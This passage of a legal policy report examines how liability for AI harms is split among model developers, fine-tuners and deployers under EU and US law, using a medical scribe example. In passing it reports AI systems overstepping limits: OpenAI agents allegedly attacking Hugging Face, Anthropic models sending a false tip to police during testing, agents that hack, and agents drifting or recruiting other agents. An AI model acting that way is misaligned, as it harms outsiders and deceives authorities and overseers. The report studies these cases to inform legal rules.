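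| 2 December 2026 | System providers and deployers | New ban on AI-made sexual images without consent and child abuse material |
| 2 August 2027 | Providers of models released before August 2025 | Articles 53 and 55 |
| 2 December 2027 | Providers and deployers of systems with high-risk uses (Annex III) | High-risk duties, originally due in August 2026 |
| 2 August 2028 | Providers and deployers of high-risk regulated products (Annex I) | High-risk duties, originally due in August 2027 |

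Articles 25 and 26 are among the postponed provisions, so for now developers carry most of the Act's binding safety duties, while a hospital or an integrator has relatively few. The European Union attributed the delay to the late arrival of technical standards and national supervisors, so the delay doesn't reflect a decision to put more of the burden on developers.

If the scribe is a medical device, the high-risk duties will apply to it from August 2028 and may be lighter than those now in the Act. By August 2027 the Commission must specify where existing product law already gives equal protection, and it can limit the Act's duties there, including those in Article 25. Companies that withhold the help or written agreements Article 25 requires will face fines of up to €15m or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover.

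The new ban on sexual images applies different tests to providers and deployers for the same harm. A provider may not supply a system intended to make such images. It also may not supply one that foreseeably and repeatedly makes them without significant technical modification, unless it has reasonable safeguards. A deployer breaks the ban only if it uses a system for the purpose of making such images. The ban also covers some cases the compute test misses. A company that removed the safeguards from an image model and sold the result as a tool for undressing people in images would break the law however little compute it used.

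### State laws in the United States

California and New York place almost all duties on the developers of the largest models. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, covers companies that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish a report on each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Those with annual revenue above $500m must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act was signed in December 2025 and later amended to resemble California's law. It applies from 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident.

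California's SB 53 counts operations used in later fine-tuning toward its computing threshold, but it covers only companies that have used, or intend to use, that much computing power themselves. A company that removes a frontier model's safeguards using little computing power has no duties under SB 53, so the law has the same gap as the EU's compute test.

Colorado divides duties between developers and deployers. Its original AI Act, passed in 2024, would have required both to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by high-risk systems. The legislature postponed that law and, in May 2026, replaced it with a narrower one, SB 26-189, which applies from 1 January 2027. The new law covers automated systems that materially influence important decisions, such as those about jobs, loans or health care. Developers must give deployers information about a system's intended uses and limits.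 Deployers must tell people that they are using the system and, after an unfavourable decision, explain the outcome and offer human review.

The difference fits the harms each state had in mind. A model that could help someone build a weapon is dangerous wherever it is used, so California and New York start with the company that trained it. Discrimination depends much more on how an employer or hospital uses a system. These laws would leave much of the medical scribe example uncovered. In California, only the developer would have duties, and only if its model was large enough. In Colorado, software that drafts notes would probably fall outside the law, but if the software influenced who received treatment, both its supplier and the hospital could have duties.

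### Whether to regulate fine-tuners directly

Williams and colleagues compare three ways of dealing with companies that modify someone else's model by fine-tuning it or building tools and software around it.

One option is to directly regulate downstream companies, meaning those that modify other developers' models. A regulator could then act against a dangerous modification without waiting for the original developer to notice it, and well-meaning companies would know what they had to do. Even a light duty to register would help a regulator learn how many such companies there are and what they change. The main objection is that there are too many to regulate easily. By early 2025 the hosting site Hugging Face alone held more than 900,000 models, many of them apparently modified versions of others. Compliance would cost small firms proportionately more, so some might leave the market and others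 might ignore the rules. Many could not do the safety work well because they lack information about the original model or access to it. Economic modelling also suggests that weak rules that apply only to downstream companies can make products less safe.

Another option is to make developers guard against what others might do with their models. Rules could require them to test how modifications raise risk, vet customers, monitor fine-tuning, or run extra checks on anyone who uses more than, for example, 10 per cent of the compute used to train the original model. Regulators would have far fewer companies to supervise, and several developers already do some of this. However, most of these measures are impractical once the weights are public, and no developer can predict every modification. A developer held responsible for its customers' actions might forbid useful changes or monitor customers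 intrusively. If the rules covered only the parent company, it could set up a subsidiary to do the prohibited training.

The remaining option is to clarify how negligence law applies or publish voluntary guidance, without adding new regulation. This avoids burdening companies whose modifications never hurt anyone. But a lawsuit comes only after the harm and may fail for lack of proof, and companies can ignore guidance.

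Williams and colleagues favour issuing guidance now, requiring regulated developers to plan for modifications, and adding direct duties for fine-tuners only if serious harms continued. The duties they sketch start with models that the law already regulates. A fine-tuner would be covered if it had intentionally or knowingly altered the safeguards significantly, or if it had other reasons to believe that it might have created an unacceptable risk, such as a warning from the developer or a large gain in dangerous capabilities. It would have to register and then show either that the risk was acceptable or that it had taken effective measures to reduce it.

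This approach handles the earlier examples better than measuring compute does. The company that removed a regulated model's safeguards using little compute would be covered immediately. The company that changed little could still be covered because it used a lot of compute, but it could meet its duty by showing that the original safety case (the developer's structured argument that the model is safe enough) still held.

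The weak point is the word "knowingly". A fine-tuner that accidentally weakens a model's safety training won't know unless it retests the model, so it could stay outside the rules by not testing. A general duty to retest would fix that but would bring back the problem of numbers. A less burdensome compromise would be to have the developer supply a short standard test and require every fine-tuner of a regulated model to run it. Williams and colleagues already recommend, as voluntary guidance, that developers provide or suggest such tests.

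### AI agents and unclear roles

An AI agent pursues a goal over many steps and chooses its own actions and tools. *Regulating AI Agents* argues that the AI Act depends on three assumptions that fit agents poorly: a system has clear boundaries when it is released, its risks stay fairly stable, and separate organisations hold separate roles.

The paper's main example is an experiment in which Anthropic had its model Claude run a small office shop. The first attempt went poorly, but a version with better models and oversight did much better in Anthropic's own offices. The same system then lost more than $1,000 at the *Wall Street Journal*, where it gave away a PlayStation and ordered live fish. The stakes were trivial, but the provider's experience with the system in one office was a poor guide to its performance in another. A deployer that followed the instructions perfectly could still meet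 failures nobody had seen before.

Agents also make Article 25 harder to apply, because each of its three routes requires a company to rebrand a system, modify it or give it a new purpose. Reed and colleagues note that an agent's behaviour can drift over many interactions, and that it can recruit other agents to help. If an AI scribe that could also manage appointments began ranking patients by urgency to help fill the calendar, it would be doing high-risk work even though no company had decided to change its purpose.

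The Commission's draft guidelines partly address this. They extend the high-risk rules to connected agents whose linked actions serve a high-risk purpose, according to the law firm Arthur Cox. That would help a regulator classify the scribe and the tools it works with, but not necessarily decide which company is the provider if the agents come from several. The written agreements between suppliers are similarly difficult, because a provider can sign them only with suppliers it knows about, and an agent may choose a new tool mid-task. Limiting the agent to an approved list of tools would solve this but make it less useful.

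Reed and colleagues would keep the business that uses the agent primarily responsible, but give more weight to the role of upstream companies. They point out that a risk can arise from combining several companies' technologies and appear only in use, so even full disclosure by every supplier might not reveal it. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the AI Office was still preparing guidelines on the value chain and on substantial modification. Those guidelines could settle whether a change in an agent's behaviour counts as a modification when no company has altered the software.

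## Liability to the injured person under present law

A regulator can fine a company that breaches its duties under the AI Act, but the Act gives an injured person no right to damages. The Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) talks with a member of the European Parliament about the gaps this left. A patient injured by the medical scribe therefore has to rely on the general law of negligence and product liability.

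### Fault and strict liability

A patient who sues a company for negligence normally has to prove that the company owed a duty to take reasonable care, breached it and so caused an injury. In American law, a company owes this duty to everyone it foreseeably puts at risk, with or without a contract (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024, *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*). A developer could therefore owe a duty to a patient it has never dealt with. Courts often treat the breach of a safety statute as strong evidence of negligence, so the duties that regulators assign also matter in lawsuits. Complying with the statute usually isn't enough to prove that a company took reasonable care.

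Under strict product liability, the patient has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury, but not that anyone was careless. Suppose the scribe writes ten times the right dose, although every company in the chain ran all the tests a reasonable company would. Under negligence law the patient bears the loss, but under strict product liability the manufacturer pays if an error of that size makes the scribe less safe than people are entitled to expect.

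Strict liability is less strict than its name suggests. A scribe that makes occasional mistakes is not necessarily defective, and the patient still has to show that a defect caused the injury. Van der Merwe and colleagues also point out that American product liability mixes strict standards with others that resemble negligence, and that the mix varies from state to state.

### When a liable company cannot pay

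Suppose the wrong dose leaves the patient needing lifelong care, with a total loss of $10m. A court finds all three companies liable and puts the developer's share at 30 per cent, the fine-tuner's at 50 per cent and the hospital's at 20 per cent. If all three can pay, the developer ends up paying $3m, the fine-tuner $5m and the hospital $2m under either of the main rules. The rules produce different results if the fine-tuner is bankrupt and uninsured.

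Under several liability, each company owes the patient only its own share. The patient collects $5m from the developer and the hospital but never receives the fine-tuner's $5m. Under joint and several liability, the patient can collect the whole $10m from either the developer or the hospital. If the developer pays, it can recover $2m from the hospital in contribution but nothing from the fine-tuner, so it bears $8m. If the patient collects from the hospital instead, the hospital bears $7m. Some legal systems keep the patient's choice from determining who bears the missing share by spreading it over the solvent companies in proportion to their own shares, here 3 to 2.

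| Rule when the fine-tuner cannot pay | Patient loses ($m) | Developer pays ($m) | Hospital pays ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Joint and several, patient collects from the developer | 0 | 8 | 2 |
| Joint and several, patient collects from the hospital | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Joint and several, missing share spread | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| Mixed, missing share spread | 2 | 4.8 | 3.2 |

The last row follows a rule like the one California uses in most negligence cases. Companies are jointly and severally liable for financial losses, such as medical bills, but only severally liable for pain and suffering. The example uses $6m in financial losses and $4m for pain and suffering, and leaves out California's separate caps on medical claims. The patient does not recover the fine-tuner's half of the $4m.

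Other American states use a threshold. Texas generally makes a defendant jointly liable only if its share of responsibility exceeds 50 per cent. Neither the developer's share nor the hospital's would exceed that, so the patient would lose $5m, as under several liability.

### Who should bear the missing share

The argument for joint and several liability that best fits AI is about causation. A finding that the developer was 30 per cent responsible reflects how badly it behaved compared with the other companies, not the share of the injury it caused. If the error needed both a susceptible model and bad training data, as emergent misalignment does, the injury would not have happened without the developer's contribution. The percentages are useful for dividing the cost between the companies, but they are a weaker reason to deny the patient full compensation.

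Companies object that a hospital that was 2 per cent at fault, because a tired clinician missed a line of a note, could have to pay the whole $10m even though it did nothing to cause the fine-tuner's bankruptcy. Patients' lawyers also have a reason to look for some small fault in whichever company has the most money, which in an AI value chain will often be the developer. Thresholds like the one in Texas address this objection, but the patient then bears the loss of whatever the bankrupt company cannot pay.

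A patient can't guard against the insolvency of the company that fine-tuned the scribe's model, having had no say in choosing it. The hospital chose its supplier and could have asked for proof of insurance, and a developer that sells access to its model could have required the same of its customers. Joint and several liability gives both of them a reason to ask. The developer of an open-weight model can't vet those who fine-tune it, so for that developer the rule works more like a tax on releasing the model. Even a developer that can vet its customers might respond by refusing to deal with small firms.

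Joint and several liability also makes proof easier for the patient. Under several liability, each defendant gains by blaming a company that is bankrupt or absent from the case, and the patient has to rebut arguments about how someone else's software works. Under joint and several liability, the companies argue among themselves about who was at fault after the patient has been paid. They are better placed to do this because they have the test results and the logs.

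Neither rule makes the fine-tuner more careful, because a company with $1m in assets can lose no more than $1m, whether the unpaid remainder falls on the patient or on its business partners. The choice of rule decides who has a reason to watch that company. For personal injuries, the case for putting the remainder on the business partners seems stronger because, unlike the patient, they can do something about the risk.

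### The EU's Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, replaces the strict liability rules of 1985. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. (A correction in May 2026 changed the date from 9 December.) Older products stay under the old rules, but a substantial modification can bring them under the new ones.

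The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) now counts software as a product. Under its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, this covers AI systems and software that customers use over the internet, but excludes pure information, such as an e-book or "mere source code". The directive does not mention model weights. A court would probably treat them as software because they function as a program when run, but a developer could argue otherwise.

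Under the Directive, people, but not companies, can claim compensation for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and loss of private data. Discrimination, invasion of privacy and purely financial loss are not grounds for a claim on their own. The patient who received the wrong dose is covered, but a job applicant unfairly rejected by a recruitment tool has to use other laws.

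**Who is liable.** In the scribe example, the fine-tuner sells the finished product and is its manufacturer. It is liable for defects in the components it builds in, including the model. The developer is the manufacturer of a component, and the patient can sue it too if the model was defective and made the scribe defective. If either company is based outside the EU, the patient can also sue its importer or authorised representative.

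The hospital isn't a manufacturer unless it develops a product for its own use or substantially modifies one, so its liability normally depends on national rules about medical negligence. Under Article 13, a company's liability to the patient isn't reduced when someone else's act or omission contributed to the damage, so the fine-tuner can't pay less because a clinician should have caught the error. The patient's own negligence can reduce the award, however.

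Developers of free and open-source software are not liable for its defects if they supply it outside a commercial activity. A company that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for its defects, and the developer does not share that liability. Under the recitals, software counts as commercial when the supplier charges for it or collects personal data for purposes beyond improving it. A developer that charges licence fees for the scribe's model would not be exempt. It is less clear whether a large company that gives its weights away to attract customers to its other services would be exempt, because a product supplied free of charge can still be part of a commercial activity.

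A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service, becomes a manufacturer. Product safety law determines what counts as substantial. Where it sets no threshold, a change is substantial if it alters the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original manufacturer did not foresee in its risk assessment, and also increases the risk or changes the hazard. Because this test depends on the change's effects, a company that removed a model's safeguards could be liable as a manufacturer even if it used far less computing power than the AI Act's threshold. But the requirement that the change be unforeseen is awkward for AI, because any competent developer now foresees that people will remove safeguards.

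A company that modified a product can escape liability by proving that the defect lay in a part its modification did not affect. That defence makes sense for a refurbished washing machine, but a fine-tuner would struggle to show that any part of the model was unaffected, given emergent misalignment.

Manufacturers can usually defend themselves under the Directive by showing that the defect probably arose after the product went on sale, but they lose this defence if the cause was software, a missing safety update or a substantial modification within their control. The Directive defines control broadly. A manufacturer has it if it authorises or consents to a modification, or if it can still supply updates. A developer that runs a fine-tuning service has plainly authorised its customers' changes. One that publishes weights under a licence allowing modification has arguably consented to changes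 as well. However, according to the recitals, merely making it technically possible to add a component does not count as consent to adding it. If courts extend that reasoning to modification, publishing the weights would reduce both a developer's control and its liability.

**Proof.** The patient still has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link, but several rules make this easier. A patient with a plausible claim can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The court will presume that the product was defective if the defendant does not comply with that order, if the product did not meet mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use. Once the AI Act's safety requirements apply, a breach of them can therefore help a patient win.

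If proof is still excessively difficult because of technical complexity, the patient only has to show that the product was likely defective, or that the defect likely caused the harm. Under the recitals, which give AI as an example, the patient need not explain how the system works. The defendant can rebut all these presumptions. Only parties to the case can be required to disclose evidence, so the patient has good reason to sue the developer as well as the company that sold the scribe.

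Two defences matter particularly to developers. A component maker is not liable if the defect came from the finished product's design or from instructions given by that product's manufacturer. A company can also avoid liability if nobody could have discovered the defect using the most advanced scientific knowledge accessible to anyone at the time. A developer therefore cannot use this defence merely because its own staff missed the research on emergent misalignment. If the model stays within the developer's control, discoveries made during that period count too.

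Companies liable under the Directive for the same damage are jointly and severally liable, which according to the recitals is needed to protect injured people. A company that has paid can seek recourse from the others under national law. Under a special rule, a manufacturer can agree not to seek recourse from a small software maker whose component it uses. No contract can limit what any of these companies owes the injured person.

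Joint and several liability helps the patient only if at least one other company is liable. Suppose again that the fine-tuner is bankrupt. If the model itself was defective, the patient can collect the full $10m from the developer. If the developer proves that the defect came entirely from the fine-tuner's design, the developer owes nothing, and the patient has only a negligence claim against the hospital. The Directive allows countries to set up compensation schemes for such cases but does not require them to.

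All 27 member states had until 9 December 2026 to pass national laws putting the EU Product Liability Directive into effect. With less than four months left, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Twelve countries had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no visible progress. Baird (2026) gave the same count of finished laws and drafts in September. Germany's parliament then scheduled a vote for 8 October (Hausding, 2026, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*), and the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026) reported that the bill had passed. The German rules cover apps, software and AI systems from 9 December, according to Nicolas's *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026).

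People generally can't enforce a directive against a private company until their country has passed it into law. In countries that miss the deadline, patients may have to rely on the old rules, which courts must interpret in line with the new ones as far as they can. National laws will still differ after every country has acted. Reed Smith notes that Finland will continue to exclude the defence that a defect was undiscoverable, while Germany keeps it for most products. A developer could therefore be liable in Finland but not in Germany for the same undiscoverable defect.

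### Component suppliers in American law

American courts have a long-standing rule for companies that supply parts of other companies' products. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, a component supplier is liable in two situations. In the first, the component was defective and the defect caused the harm. In the second, the supplier substantially participated in integrating the component into the product's design, the integration made the product defective, and that defect caused the harm. A company that sells a sound, general-purpose valve is not liable merely because somebody fitted it to the wrong machine.

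*AI Liability Along the Value Chain* (2025), in the *Journal of Tort Law*, applies this doctrine to AI. It divides development into programming, fine-tuning and implementation, and notes that other companies may supply parts, such as labelled data. It proposes five considerations for deciding which companies should be liable: their relative expertise, the stage at which safety measures would be most efficient, the context in which the system is used, whether a supplier should have foreseen the particular use and its risks, and how far each company took part in the outcome.

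Most of these point to the fine-tuner in the case of the scribe. It knows that the product will record doses, it is the first company that can test the altered model on medical conversations, and it designed the software that files the notes. The developer looks more like the seller of the valve, provided its model was sound, but soundness is hard to define for a general-purpose model. If a model becomes dangerous after training on data that does not make competing models dangerous, a court could call that susceptibility a defect in the component, and the developer would be liable even though it took no part in designing the scribe.

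Expertise and participation can also support opposite conclusions about an open-weight model, as capability and control do. The article doesn't specify how much each consideration should count, so courts would have to resolve such conflicts case by case.

The participation test can unfortunately make a developer liable for a product it helps make safer. Under the Restatement's comments, technical advice about a component is not by itself substantial participation, so giving the fine-tuner test results should not count. Helping to design the scribe's dose checker might count, and a cautious developer could therefore decline to do it even where joint work would be the cheapest way to prevent errors.

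### Ramakrishnan's defence of negligence

In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan defends negligence as the main doctrine for companies that develop and release foundation models, though many legal scholars have argued that it is the wrong basis for AI liability. Part of Ramakrishnan's argument is that a strictly liable developer pays for all the harm its model does but receives only part of the benefit.

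Suppose, for example, that a model would earn its developer $5m, bring other people $50m in benefits, and cause $10m of harm that no reasonable precaution could prevent. Under strict liability, the developer would lose $5m by releasing the model, so it would withhold it and society would forgo a net gain of $45m. Under negligence law, a court can consider the $50m when deciding whether releasing the model was reasonable.

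Under this approach, the people who suffer the $10m of harm get no compensation. A developer that can't lose money on unavoidable harm also has less reason to consider releasing a slightly less useful but much safer model, unless a court can compare the two models. The argument for this approach is strong when thousands of researchers use an open-weight model for free, but weak for the scribe, whose developer charges for the benefit and could add the cost of injuries to its licence fees.

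Ramakrishnan's other main argument concerns coverage. Product liability developed around the sale of finished goods, and Ramakrishnan identifies open-source release, private access, the storage and transmission of weights, and a developer's use of its own model as areas where its scope is limited. Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives, also has a gap for models that a developer hands to others. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that courts typically decline to apply it to a manufacturer once the dangerous object has left its possession. A duty of reasonable care isn't limited in these ways, because a company can be careless in publishing weights, giving a customer access or securing a server.

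The duty does not make the developer liable for every harm that follows. When someone misuses a model, American courts usually ask whether the misuse was foreseeable, and van der Merwe and colleagues expect courts to disagree on this. Public warnings from AI companies make serious misuse easier to foresee. But some courts have protected gun manufacturers from liability even for foreseeable shootings, because they considered that liability undesirable.

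Ramakrishnan would change negligence law in two ways. Developers would owe a wider duty where a model causes financial or emotional harm by behaving much as a human wrongdoer would. And if a model did something resembling a crime, or plainly failed to perform as safely as people could legitimately expect, the injured person could take the case to a jury without further evidence of carelessness. The second change would bring American law close to the EU's presumption for obvious malfunctions, but an American jury could still decide that the developer had been careful enough, whereas care is no defence under the Directive.

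Ramakrishnan also concedes a serious weakness in liability of any kind. The threat of lawsuits discourages a developer from looking for dangers in its model and from telling others what it finds, because an injured person can later use that evidence against it. This does extra damage in a value chain, where fine-tuners and hospitals depend on the developer's results. Courts cannot fix this by ordering disclosure, because a company can't disclose results from tests it never ran. Ramakrishnan concludes that regulators or neutral experts need the power to make sure developers investigate.

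### Cases that test the line between model maker and deployer

Courts have been fairly quick to hold deployers responsible for what their chatbots tell customers. Two years before the German ruling against the cosmetic surgery clinic, a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements (cited in Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026, *Law at the Speed of AI*). Cases against companies further upstream are newer and less settled.

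*Garcia v. Character Technologies* came closest to testing the component-supplier doctrine on a language model. A mother in Florida sued the maker of the Character.AI chatbot app after her 14-year-old son, who had talked with its characters for months, died by suicide. She also sued Google, alleging that it had contributed to the underlying technology. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed most of the claims to proceed. The judge treated the app as a product where the complaint concerned its design rather than the ideas its characters expressed, and accepted that Google could be liable as a component maker if the allegations were true. The parties told the court in January 2026 that they had agreed to settle, so no jury will decide whether Google took part to the degree the doctrine requires. The ruling shows that such a claim can survive an early challenge, which matters because many defendants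 settle at that point.

*Mobley v. Workday* is a discrimination case against a software supplier that sits between model makers and employers. Derek Mobley applied for more than a hundred jobs with employers that used Workday's screening software, and alleges that the software rejected him because of his race, age and disability. Workday replied that it was not the employer. In July 2024 a federal court in California let the case continue on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent, because they had allegedly delegated the rejection of applicants to its software. The court distinguished this from supplying a spreadsheet, which takes no part in the decision. In May 2025 it provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 and over to join a collective action. Neither order decided whether the software discriminates. If the agency theory holds, a supplier that automates its customers'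 decisions could become directly liable, even if its contracts clearly leave responsibility with those customers.

*People v. OpenAI Foundation*, which California filed on 16 November 2026, involves harm that allegedly happened before any deployer had the model. Blycha and colleagues report that the suit followed several alleged cyberattacks involving OpenAI's agents and models, including a July 2026 incident at Hugging Face. The state alleges that OpenAI endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, and that it made misleading statements about safety. The case is in its first weeks, and the companies that were attacked did not bring it.

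An injured person in Europe might find the Product Liability Directive of little use after an accident of this kind. A manufacturer is not liable if it proves that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service, and a developer could argue that a model still under test meets that description. If that argument succeeded, the injured person would have to prove negligence, and there would be no downstream company to share the damages.

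## Proposals for dividing AI liability by statute

Present law leaves at least two problems open for a chain of companies. It does not make clear who pays when an AI agent harms outsiders while its developer is still testing it. It also gives little guidance on how a developer and a fine-tuner should split the loss when both contributed to an injury. Legislators have drafted several statutes that would resolve parts of these problems. The drafts differ in whom an injured person can sue, what that person has to prove, what shifts liability from one company to another, and how the companies that pay later divide the loss among themselves.

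The most detailed proposal is the AI LEAD Act, a 2025 U.S. Senate bill by Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley that would create a federal version of product liability for AI. On 1 October 2026, according to a release carried by Targeted News Service, Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which concerns agents that hack. Six days later, Representative Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act of 2025 would instead protect developers that disclose enough about their models. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025.

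| Proposal | Whom the victim can sue | What the victim must show | What moves liability | How the payers settle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Developers, and deployers in some cases | Carelessness, a broken promise about the product, or a defect | A deployer's modification or misuse, or a developer that cannot pay | A deployer can recover from the developer; no rule between two developers |
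| AI Agent Accountability Act | Operators and developers of agents that hack | Operator: it knew the agent would act recklessly. Developer: it lacked reasonable safeguards and should have known the agent could hack | Each answers for its own conduct | None reported |
| CLAIM Act (draft) | Developers of agents | Harm, even if the developer took reasonable care | None reported | None reported |
| RISE Act | Professionals who use AI, and developers without protection | Against a protected developer: recklessness or wilful misconduct | Disclosure by the developer | No formula |
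| AI Liability Directive | Anyone at fault under national law | Fault, with help in proving its effect on the AI's output | National law | National law |

None of the American bills had become law by early December 2026. The wtfvote.us tracking page *AI LEAD Act* lists no action on that bill after its referral to the Senate Judiciary Committee on the day Durbin introduced it. Any bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

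### The case for relying on existing law

The Trump administration would rather not have a new statute. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, argue that existing liability law would work better than new rules (Eastland, *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, 2026). The usual economic reason is that a company facing damages has a motive to look for dangers before it releases a model, without a regulator having to tell it which tests to run (Axios, *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, 2026).

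In *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, Stanciuc (2026) quotes Bessent telling Congress in September that safety depends on making creators "liable for what they build and generate". Existing law doesn't settle when creators are liable. Eastland reports that few precedents define who is responsible for a rogue agent or how careful its developer has to be. Ben Hayum, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, says it is unsettled whether AI companies must secure their models against contributing to harm, and whether users share responsibility for what they tell a model to do. A developer and a deployer in court together will probably blame each other.

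Criminal law has a gap because the main American hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires intent, which is hard to prove when an AI agent chose the attack itself. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, warns that an agent could do things that would be crimes for a human without anyone being liable. His warning is most convincing for criminal penalties and for harm that reasonable care would not have prevented. A developer that carelessly let an agent reach outside systems could still owe damages for negligence.

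Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, argued at a Senate hearing on 30 September that existing law could apply to AI agents. According to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), he said that state tort law and the federal ban on unfair and deceptive trade practices could both be used, because the common law adapts to new situations. He nevertheless urged Congress to make developers strictly liable. The two positions are compatible because courts can extend negligence law to agents, but doing so takes years of cases and still leaves victims uncompensated when nobody was careless.

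Meanwhile, the administration's new task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told developers on 9 October to disclose incidents immediately and remedy all the harm, after Anthropic disclosed that its models had sent a false tip to police during testing. The task force's statement threatened unspecified consequences but gave injured people no new right to sue.

### The AI LEAD Act

The sponsors' main idea, summarised in Senator Hawley's office's *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, is to classify AI systems as products so that companies have a reason to design them safely instead of rushing them to market. A claimant could win against a developer by proving any of the following, along with the harm it caused:

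- careless design;
- careless instructions or warnings;
- a broken express promise about the product;
- a defect that made the product unreasonably dangerous in foreseeable use or misuse.

Liability for a dangerous defect would be strict. The bill also covers more kinds of harm than the EU's Product Liability Directive does, including financial and reputational injury. A job applicant rejected by a faulty recruitment tool could therefore have a claim.

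Claims about careless design would be harder to prove than the list suggests. The claimant would have to show that a reasonable alternative design could have reduced the risk, unless the actual design was "manifestly unreasonable". For a language model, this might mean showing that different training data would have prevented the error, which requires expensive experts. To help claimants, the bill would let a court infer a defect from an accident of a kind that defects ordinarily cause. If a product broke a safety rule, the court would have to treat it as defective with respect to the risk the rule addresses. Following the rule would count in the developer's favour but would not protect it completely.

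The bill's definitions fit emergent misalignment fairly well. "Design" includes the choice of training data, fine-tuning, and unexpected behaviours that appear in the product. A developer would escape strict liability for harm caused "solely" by a substantial modification. If a harm occurs only when a susceptible model is fine-tuned on bad data, the modification is not the sole cause, so a developer whose model was defective would remain liable.

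A substantial modification must also be one that the developer neither authorised nor reasonably anticipated. The developer of an open-weight model would struggle to show this if the model's licence permits fine-tuning. A deployer that substantially modifies a product becomes liable as a developer, but a change that the licence allowed would not count as a substantial modification. The fine-tuner in the scribe example would still be liable, because the bill separately treats any company that designs or codes an AI system as a developer.

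The hospital would be liable as a developer only if it substantially modified the scribe or intentionally misused it. Otherwise, the court would have to dismiss the hospital from the case on request, provided that the developer is a party, is within the court's jurisdiction and can pay. If the developer is insolvent or outside the court's jurisdiction, the claimant could hold the hospital liable to the same extent as the developer.

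This stand-in rule protects the patient and gives the hospital a reason to check its suppliers' finances. But a small clinic that used a product exactly as instructed could have to pay for a defect it couldn't have found. Under the bill, a deployer that pays for the developer's fault can recover the money and its legal fees from the developer, but this right of indemnity is worthless if the developer is bankrupt. The bill would help more with foreign developers, which would have to appoint an agent in the United States to receive lawsuits before offering their products there. A developer that ignored this requirement would be banned from deploying its product, but the ban wouldn't remove open weights that Americans had already downloaded.

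The bill's drafting also has a gap, because it refers to "the developer" as if every product had only one. The scribe has two, the company that trained the model and the fine-tuner that built the product. Suppose that the company that trained the model is 30 per cent responsible for the $10m injury, the fine-tuner 50 per cent and the hospital 20 per cent, but the fine-tuner is bankrupt and each company is liable only for its own share.

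| Whom the court treats as "the developer" | Patient loses ($m) | Model's developer pays ($m) | Hospital pays ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bankrupt fine-tuner | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| The solvent company that trained the model | 5 | 3 | 2 |

In the top row, the hospital owes $5m in the fine-tuner's place and $2m under state law for its own carelessness. In the bottom row, the court dismisses the hospital from the federal claim, so it owes only the $2m under state law. The $5m difference would depend on the meaning of one word in a bill that does not address chains of this kind.

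The rule on shared fault is unclear too. If a developer and a deployer both contributed, each may be jointly and severally liable "for the portion of harm caused by that person's conduct", but joint and several liability normally means liability for the whole harm. The Senate Judiciary Committee's section-by-section summary says the two may be jointly and severally liable, without mentioning portions. A hospital that misused the scribe and was 20 per cent responsible for $10m of harm would owe the patient $2m if it were liable only for its portion, and up to $10m if it were liable for the whole.

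The bill would give companies little direct help, even though its headings mention harm to a "business or consumer". Only individuals, groups of individuals, and federal or state attorneys general could sue under the bill, so Hugging Face could not have sued under it after OpenAI's agents attacked the company in July 2026. An attorney general might also have had difficulty, because the tests for defects apply to the product at the time of "sale or distribution", and OpenAI had not yet released the models involved.

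The law firm Barnes & Thornburg raises a different objection, which is that the bill would apply to lawsuits filed after it passed even if the harm occurred earlier. That could be unfair to companies that followed the law at the time, and it can't change how careful they were. It would also let families harmed before the bill passed sue under the new rules, which is presumably why it appeals to the sponsors, whose findings mention teenagers who died after a chatbot exploited them.

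Another Senate draft, the Trump America AI Act, would spread the duty more evenly by requiring both developers and deployers to take care to prevent foreseeable harm, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026). It would override certain state AI laws but allow states to give greater protection. The firm suggests that this combination may not produce the single federal rulebook the draft is meant to create.

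### Liability for what agents do

Hawley and Murphy's bill would address the gap in the hacking statute by making operators and developers criminally and civilly liable for hacking by AI agents (Graham 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). An operator is whoever runs the agent, which includes most deployers.

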